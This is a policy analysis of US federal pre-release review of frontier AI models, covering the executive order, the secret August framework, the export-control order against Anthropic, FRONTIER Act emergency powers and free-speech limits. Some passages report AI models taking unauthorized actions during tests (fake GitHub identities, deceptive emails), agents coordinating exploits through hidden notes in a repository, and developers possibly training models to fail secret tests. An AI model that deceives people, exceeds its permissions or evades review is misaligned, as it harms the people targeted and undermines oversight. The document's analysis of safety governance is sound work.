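A capability threshold does not have to be secret, since OpenAI publishes its own. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That description gives an attacker nothing useful but would let another developer judge roughly whether its own model was close. The NSA could publish a similar threshold and keep its test problems classified.

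### How the order sets up the review

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the process. The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

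The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Under the order, the 30 days come before the model goes to "other trusted partners" for early access, although press reports often describe the period as coming before public release. The order sets no time limit on the partners' stage, so public release could come months after the government's 30 days end.

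The developer and the government choose the partners together, aiming to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organizations that might get access to covered models. But it includes no criteria for choosing among them, and a community bank may not have anyone on staff who can use such a model well.

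The clause that disclaims mandatory licensing prevents anyone from reading that section of the order as authority for a licensing system. It does not restrict powers that agencies have under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, its developer could leave the program but could not use the order to sue over the missed deadline.

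The Congressional Research Service identified several ways the review could fall short. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding. If federal systems hold sensitive details about the most capable models, attackers have a new reason to break into those systems.

The order gives CAISI no named role, though it directs the lead agencies to consult CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A Commerce Department spokesperson would not discuss the omission of CAISI with Axios' *AI+ Government*.

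### What is known about the August framework

Officials finished the framework by the order's August 1 deadline. On August 4, the White House held staff-level meetings about it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller AI companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, but the White House decided not to publish the framework either. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the details may have changed since.

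According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, present national security risks, and are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" could extend the review beyond hacking to biological weapons, or it could be loose shorthand for the order's cyber threshold. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

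The administration encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testers would then see something close to what customers will get, including the safeguards. But they would find any serious problem late, when the company may have promised customers a release date and retraining would cost the most.

The framework does not cover open-weight models and includes an assurance that it does not restrict them after release. If risk were the only consideration, the government would cover them, because nobody can recall published weights. The reason for the exclusion may be practical. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish many of the strongest open-weight models and are unlikely to submit them to the NSA before release, so a voluntary review would mainly slow their American competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.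 Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some of those competitors still see a disadvantage in being excluded, because they expect customers to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and according to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If that is right, the framework would restrict internal use, which release rules usually don't cover. The restriction would also hinder research at a developer that relies on its newest model for that work.

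The security precautions make sense. In July 2026, during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, Nolan reports. These included creating fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

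The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner noted that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, and the United States would then lose a second opinion from one of the few other governments that can test them.

### GPT-5.6 and later releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the framework existed, and its rollout is the best-documented example of the review so far. OpenAI described its plans and the model's capabilities to the government before the June 26 launch, which was limited at the government's request. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the limit "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, and said OpenAI was trying to reach general availability as fast as it could. OpenAI launched the model broadly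 on July 9.

The restricted stage lasted 13 days. The order's 30 days apply to an earlier period, when the government has access to the model before any partners do. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how long officials had already had the model. By early August, about 100 organizations had been approved for access to advanced models, according to De Mooy, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

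The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, also argues that the program is really involuntary licensing. Altman's post partly supports this, since it shows OpenAI would have preferred an open launch. But the public can't judge whether the government's request was reasonable without knowing what officials found in the model and how many security holes the partners repaired during those 13 days.

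Google said on July 21 that it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The review faced a harder test in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Altman called the government's review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the government had not asked for any changes.

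Brockman meant this as reassurance, but The Next Web (2026) said it was weaker than it sounds, because the release didn't need government approval. Officials may have asked for nothing because OpenAI's safeguards were good, or because they had too little time or expertise to find the weak points. A short public report on what they tested would have helped show which explanation was right.

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. If a developer can separate a model's dangerous functions from the rest in this way, a review could delay only those functions, and most customers would not have to wait.

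The administration has since set deadlines for some of the promises in the September accord. At a meeting on December 3, 2026, the six companies that signed it agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The standards cover controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet every deadline and still release a new model before its auditor reports.

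### Who tests, when the clock ends and what follows

The three main alternatives to the current review would all require some kind of outside assessment. They are OpenAI's proposal for federal evaluation, the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced in September 2025.

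| | Who tests | When the clock ends | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal review | The NSA and other agencies | After up to 30 days, followed by a partners' stage with no limit | Nothing under the order itself, though officials can make requests or use other laws |
| OpenAI's proposal | Federal evaluators | At a deadline, after which the developer may release the model | Recommended fixes, which the developer can reject |
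| FRONTIER Act | A licensed private verifier that the developer hires | No clock before release, but reports at least every six months | Recommended fixes, a report to the Commerce Department and, if a catastrophe is imminent, a referral for an emergency order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | No fixed end | No automatic ban, as long as the developer takes part |

Testers might discover, 20 days before a planned launch, that a certain style of prompt gets past a model's safeguards against writing malware. Under the current review, officials could ask the company to wait. Under OpenAI's proposal, they would recommend a fix and the company would decide. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a company that had cooperated with the Energy Department could go ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier might not be examining the model at that point. The test result itself would not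 stop the launch in any of these systems, and the government would need a separate power to do that.

OpenAI's deadline is a sensible protection against officials who delay a model out of neglect or spite. It would work less well with a small agency, because every missed deadline would allow a model to be released untested. It could also reward a developer for handing over its materials late. Congress could fix the second problem by pausing the deadline until the evaluators have what they asked for, but fixing the first would require more funding for the agency.

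If a company rejected the evaluators' advice and its model then caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could show a jury the evaluators' warning. That evidence matters under OpenAI's blueprint, which would let people sue over severe harm and would not give compliant companies a blanket exemption. In a review of the blueprint, Khan argues that liability would give the other duties consequences, but objects that OpenAI offers it only as a general principle. Even a well-drafted liability rule has limits, because a large enough catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

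The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work continuously instead of examining each model before launch. If a verifier decided on March 1 that a model's new ability had made the developer's precautions inadequate, it would have until March 8 to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Commerce Department. The developer would have until March 15 to describe its plans, and the verifier until March 22 to give an opinion on them. The department would receive the plans and the opinion by March 29. The model could stay on sale throughout. For an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

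A very large developer that failed to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. For a company at the tier's minimum of $5 billion in revenue over three years, $1 million is about a fifth of daily revenue, but for one earning $50 billion a year it is less than 1 percent. The section sets no penalty for refusing a recommended fix. The developer would have to describe what it intended to do, but it seems that it could choose to do nothing unless that broke its own safety framework.

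The verifiers would also be slow to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first one able to take clients. If the department took the full 180 days and licensed such a verifier the next day, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

Keeping the verifiers independent is harder. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but each developer would choose its own verifier from those with licenses. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a verifier that lost one client for being too strict might lose a fifth of its possible market, and other verifiers would see that strictness can lose clients. Khan suggests that with so few laboratories, assessment by the government could be faster and more independent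 than a new private industry. Government assessors would be more independent of the developers but less independent of the president. Congress could make private verifiers less dependent on developers by having the Commerce Department assign them and collect their fees from the developers.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the strictest entry requirement. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying them, or owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. They would also have to hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. A model would not have to pass the tests to be deployed. But the bill sets no date by which the department must stop asking for material, so officials could in practice hold up a launch by asking for more, without having to justify the delay.

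The Energy Department's laboratories are well suited to testing for nuclear and chemical dangers because they have long experience with classified weapons research. The bill would also have the department propose a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, so the testing program would be a way to learn what rules would work.

A review that ends at release can miss dangers that develop over time. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face incident to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. A test of one agent on one task would probably not have revealed this. De Mooy argues that reviewers should eventually examine whole systems of models, including the tools and data they can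 reach. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be better placed to do this than officials who have only 30 days, because the verifiers would have continuing access and would have to consider how the developer uses its models internally.

### Secrecy and predictability

The NSA keeps its test problems secret. A developer that knew them could try to avoid review by training a model to fail those problems while remaining good at hacking in general. Some problems may also rely on security flaws that the agency knows about and nobody has fixed.

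These reasons do not apply to the length of the review, the possible outcomes or the appeal process. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked with public thresholds for decades. Companies could look up the encryption key lengths or hardware speeds that triggered the rules, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy proposes the same pattern for reviewing AI models, with a fixed maximum length, a short list of possible decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to restrict it and explained why.

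A predictable review is worth money to developers and their customers. A company that knows the review takes 30 days can submit its model a month before the launch. If it doesn't know whether its model will be reviewed or how long the review will take, it can't promise a release date to the banks and hospitals that build on its models.

The uncertainty is worst for companies that were not at the August meetings. Some may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Even if few companies have models good enough to need review, as the administration could argue, a startup about to build its first such model has the most to learn from the rules, which its established competitors have already seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this complaint.

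Critics of the secrecy include people who want much less regulation and people who want more. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants mandatory federal oversight, argued that it belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

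De Mooy also proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. With so few developers, readers could probably guess which model was which. That seems a minor drawback, since the companies themselves announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the reviews of Astra and 3.5 Flash Cyber.

The choice of trusted partners is more open to abuse. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly approve the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect. The government could publish a rule requiring partners to operate critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software. Neither party's committee would qualify, and officials could still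 keep the names of individual power companies confidential.

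## Powers to stop a release under existing and proposed law

Under the current voluntary review, officials can ask a developer to delay a model's release, but they need a separate legal power to force a delay. The Commerce Department used export controls for this purpose in June 2026. Congress is considering bills that would create a power specifically for AI models.

### Why the president needs a statute

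An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. It also cannot impose a new duty on a private company, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. De Mooy points out that an executive order cannot create a licensing regime or penalties unless it enforces powers that an existing law grants. If a president required a license for every frontier model without such a law, prosecutors could not charge a company that released an unlicensed model or collect a fine from it.

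The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army needed the steel. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave the president this power. In an influential concurrence, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress.

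Congress has passed almost no law on releasing frontier models, so a president who wants to stop a release has to find an older statute that seems to apply. The main candidates are the export control laws, the Defense Production Act and the emergency economic powers laws. The newest of these dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

### The order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can privately inform a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China.

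Anthropic received such a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 12, 2026. It required the company to get a license before exporting its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or transferring them to any foreign person worldwide, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including American customers, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

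Anthropic said the government acted because officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It argued that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter, later obtained by Reuters, cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak.

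Neither explains why the department acted only against Anthropic if other models had similar weaknesses. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration's motives but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

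On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not elaborate, so it is unclear whether the company had only fixed a technical problem or had also accepted limits on its future releases.

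Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models. The controls had lasted 18 days.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). One department can therefore take a widely used product off the market by letter. That speed would be valuable in a real emergency, but nobody outside the department had to check its evidence first.

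No court reviewed the order afterward either. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23. It argued that the order went beyond the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped its suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

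### Is using a model an export?

Under US export regulations, an American company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. To apply the June order to a French student in Boston, the government would have to show that typing a question and reading the answer counts as receiving the technology inside the model.

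Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that online access to a model is a release. A user of an online service never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Giving the weights to a foreign engineer would be different, because the weights are the technology. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights than for Anthropic's customers.

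The government could respond that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. With a lot of work, a programmer can reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

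Distillation may well be easier than reverse engineering, so the comparison is not conclusive. But distillation takes a very large number of questions. Limiting how many each customer can ask would address it more precisely than cutting off someone who asks ten a day.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's legal authority plausible but the facts murky. The Harvard essay discusses another of Rozenshtein's theories, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. A detailed answer about a missile part might then be an export when a foreign user read it. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. However, it would support blocking only certain answers, while the June letter restricted whole models.

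The rules the department cited also did not fit the order well. One concerns military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to people from every foreign country. In its letter, the department did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Another rule allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A frontier model could easily meet that description, but the rule does not make every use of one an export.

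Export controls are weakest for open-weight models. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and the Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption even for its closed models. The case for the exemption would be much stronger for weights that anyone can download, so the department would have to act before a company published them.

The Biden administration wrote a general rule that would have put advanced model weights on the list of controlled items, so every developer would at least have known which requirements applied to it. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. Just Security points out that without broader rules on AI safety, the department may have little choice but to keep sending private letters to individual companies.

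### The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. The president can use it to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and to make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work. The government can also use it to collect information from industry, and Biden's 2023 order relied on the act for its reporting requirements. De Mooy mentions the act as a possible way to force companies to take part in the federal review.

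The Defense Production Act is better suited to obtaining a model than to blocking its release. The government could try to order early access for the NSA as a defense contract that takes priority over commercial work. To stop a release, it would probably have to use the power to allocate, which Congress restricted. The president may not use that power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. Scarcity would be hard to show for model weights, which can be copied for almost nothing. The chips that run a model can be scarce, so the president might be able to give the military first claim on a company's servers, which could slow a launch but would not forbid it.

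After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department has used the act to restrict certain cloud services to Russia, so it seems to cover foreign access to an online model more directly than the law on deemed exports does. The act would not let a president stop an American company from serving American customers when no foreign interest is involved.

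Harvard Law Review still describes this act as a weaker basis for the June order than export law, partly because Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials". Federal courts relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's orders against TikTok. Legion argued in its suit that the exception also protects Fable and its answers. An explanation of a court ruling looks a lot like informational material and working malware less so, but an order shutting down a whole model would stop both.

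The Supreme Court narrowed the act in February 2026. Trump had used the president's power to "regulate" importation to impose tariffs on imports from most countries. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that this power does not include tariffs, which are a kind of tax. An order blocking foreign access to an AI model would fit the act's wording more closely than tariffs did, because the act expressly lets the president prevent or prohibit transactions. But the ruling shows that the Court does not add a power Congress left out just because the president has declared an emergency.

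### How courts would read the older laws

Courts are suspicious when an agency claims a very large power under an old or vague statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The agency had based the plan on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act.

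A rule that made every frontier developer get an export license before serving any foreign customer would be clearly open to challenge under the doctrine, because it would give one department control over a major industry and Congress has debated frontier AI at length without granting such a power. A letter to one company about two models is harder to challenge on this ground, because the government can present it as an ordinary decision about particular products. An administration could try to build a licensing system one letter at a time, though judges might eventually consider the letters together.

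The government could also argue that the doctrine does not apply in national security cases, a view for which Justice Brett Kavanaugh has expressed sympathy. The tariff case did not produce a majority on the doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on it, but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, and the three liberal justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

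*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects more routine disputes about what a statute means. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Since 2024, judges have had to decide the best reading themselves, giving the agency's view weight only as far as it persuades them. If "export" could plausibly be read to include or exclude access to a chatbot, the Commerce Department would once have had a good chance of winning because of that ambiguity alone. A judge today could use the bureau's own 2016 explanation against it.

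*Loper Bright* affects export controls less than this suggests. Much of the dispute is about "release", a term that the department's regulations define, and the decision did not end a more limited form of deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations. A court could still refuse that deference here because the new reading took companies by surprise.

The export-control statute also exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or is entirely outside the department's powers, but courts rarely accept the second argument.

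Litigation is also slow. Legion sued 11 days after the June order, and the department lifted the controls a week later. These doctrines would therefore seriously hinder a permanent licensing system but do little to check an order that lasts two or three weeks.

### How an emergency order would run under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

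The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem and respond. The Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time for it.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to four congressional committees |
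| 10 | Deadline for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the hearing and decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the process by asking early, but it then has less time to prepare its case. If it asks on day 2, the Secretary must decide by day 32, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision unless a final order follows. If the developer never asks, the Secretary can issue a final order after the ten days.

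A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. There is no limit on the number of renewals, but each needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

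An order could apply to only part of what a model does. For example, the Secretary could block its hacking functions, limit the model to vetted customers or require a particular filter. Export law led the department to sort users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model.

The order would normally cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, so a developer could not evade it by slightly changing the model and renaming it. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. An unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights would probably be free to keep using them.

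A developer that violated an order could be fined up to $10 million for each day of the violation, or up to $300 million for 30 days. A person who willfully broke an order could face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. The threat of prison matters because a company with billions in revenue might otherwise treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

### Limits on the Secretary's power

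The requirement that the risk be imminent is weaker than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is only the possibility of a disaster. A model released today could create a present risk of an attack three years from now, so on a literal reading the Secretary could suspend it immediately. A court might require the disaster itself to be close, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing. Congress could settle the matter by allowing suspension only when serious harm could occur before ordinary procedures could prevent it.

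The Secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits either, even if hospitals had come to depend on it, but could choose to. The bill's licensed verifiers would weigh those benefits when judging a developer's precautions.

The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department had published methods for judging that kind of risk. This gives officials a reason not to publish any methods, since they could then skip the assessment. A better rule would require an assessment for every final order, with an explanation of the methods used.

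At the hearing, the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would judge the Secretary's own order. The government would need to show "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. In federal contracting, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower standard than more likely than not. The developer would get access to all the information the Secretary relied on. Section 8 makes no exception for classified material, so a Secretary with evidence from a spy would have to reveal it to the company or find other evidence.

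Courts could not review a provisional order on ordinary grounds, such as weak evidence, until the Secretary issued a final order. The bill would still let them hear a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. This clearly allows a challenge to the law itself, but it is less clear whether a developer could argue before the final order that the Secretary had applied a valid law to its model unconstitutionally, for instance by violating free-speech rights.

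A Secretary could abuse these rules by stopping a model on weak evidence, letting the order lapse on day 45 and never issuing a final one. The developer would lose more than six weeks of sales, over twice as long as Anthropic's models were offline. It would apparently have no way to get a court to decide whether the evidence had been good enough.

The Secretary could not repeat the maneuver on the same facts, and the congressional committees would have a copy of the order. But section 8 does not require the government to publish provisional orders, so the public might learn about one only if the developer or a member of Congress disclosed it. Allowing limited court review after about two weeks would reduce the danger without slowing the government's first response.

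A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing. The model would stay suspended in the meantime. Under section 8, the judge could pause the order only after determining that it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. In other cases, judges can often pause a government action earlier if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm.

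In return, developers would be assured that no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, except under Section 8. An order issued for that reason under any other law would be unenforceable, and the developer could go to court without waiting 45 days.

This might not have prevented the June order, because the clause depends on the government's reasons. Lutnick's letter cited misuse by foreign military intelligence. A later Secretary could use export controls again by citing the same danger without calling it imminent or catastrophic. The developer would then have to show that an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on an AI model, whatever legal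 authority the government uses. That would close the gap more reliably, though officials would need some way to protect real intelligence secrets.

### Other proposals in Congress

Another bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors the bill, which would also require companies to have a way to shut their models down. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act punishes a developer for disobeying an order but does not require it to build the means to obey one. A developer can usually turn off an online service easily, but it might struggle to stop an agent that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

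Senate negotiators have discussed a bill with a broader power, which would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

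The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. A few days before September 14, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. By September 14, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate floor and the committee in January, which should strengthen Klobuchar's demand that developers work with government experts to test their models.

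A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions, such as a landlord's duty to repair a broken staircase. It covers dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. But courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe, so it makes sense to combine the duty with a power to act earlier.

A power to block "unsafe" models could set a much lower standard than imminent catastrophic risk, and officials would be using it before release, when they had little evidence from real use. If every frontier model had to wait for a favorable decision, this would be a licensing system. Congress could instead copy the law on large mergers, under which companies notify the government and wait for a fixed period, and the government usually has to go to court to stop a deal. That would put more of the burden on officials and be easier to defend under free-speech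 law, which makes rules requiring approval before publication especially hard to justify.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is closer to the FRONTIER Act. Its House sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed in early December. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs described its emergency power as a targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the final bill used those words, they would set a clearer limit than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk, because the danger itself would have to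 be immediate.

The draft's plan to put government evaluators inside companies could also improve emergency decisions. An official who has watched a model's tests for months is less likely to overreact to a single reported jailbreak, or to miss a serious one, than an official who is new to the model.

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act differ most on state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting stricter rules in its three subject areas, and the Senate negotiators' bill would also override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act would set minimum federal standards that states could exceed, so a state might try to create its own power to suspend a model. A company could turn off an online service only in that state, because it can usually identify a customer's state more easily than their nationality.

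## Free-speech limits on rules about what models may say

If Congress passed a law on frontier models, officials would no longer have to apply an old statute that was not written for them. But the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which stops the federal and state governments from restricting freedom of speech. The amendment does not bind private companies, so a developer can choose to make its chatbot refuse any request, but a law requiring the chatbot to refuse raises a constitutional problem.

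### Whose speech is it?

If a woman asks a chatbot for a short speech against a new highway and reads it aloud at a council meeting, she is speaking, even though a machine drafted the text. If she only reads the answer at home, she is a listener, and the Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive information. The developer may also have a free-speech claim, because it trained the model and chose the principles that shape its answers.

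In an introduction reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are "inclined to say yes" to First Amendment protection for AI output. They think the rights of a program's creators may justify this protection, but they put more weight on users' rights to hear what a model produces and to speak with its help. Sunstein (2024) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that although AI is not human, restrictions on it may raise serious First Amendment issues if they affect human speakers, viewers, listeners or readers.

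*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports the focus on listeners. The Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material, and did not need to decide whether its foreign publishers had any rights.

Salib (2024) takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Salib argues that nobody communicates anything when a model produces text, so the output is not the protected speech of the model, the developer or the user. Salib's concern is that safety rules against dangerous AI will have to limit what models "say", and full constitutional protection would put many of those rules at risk.

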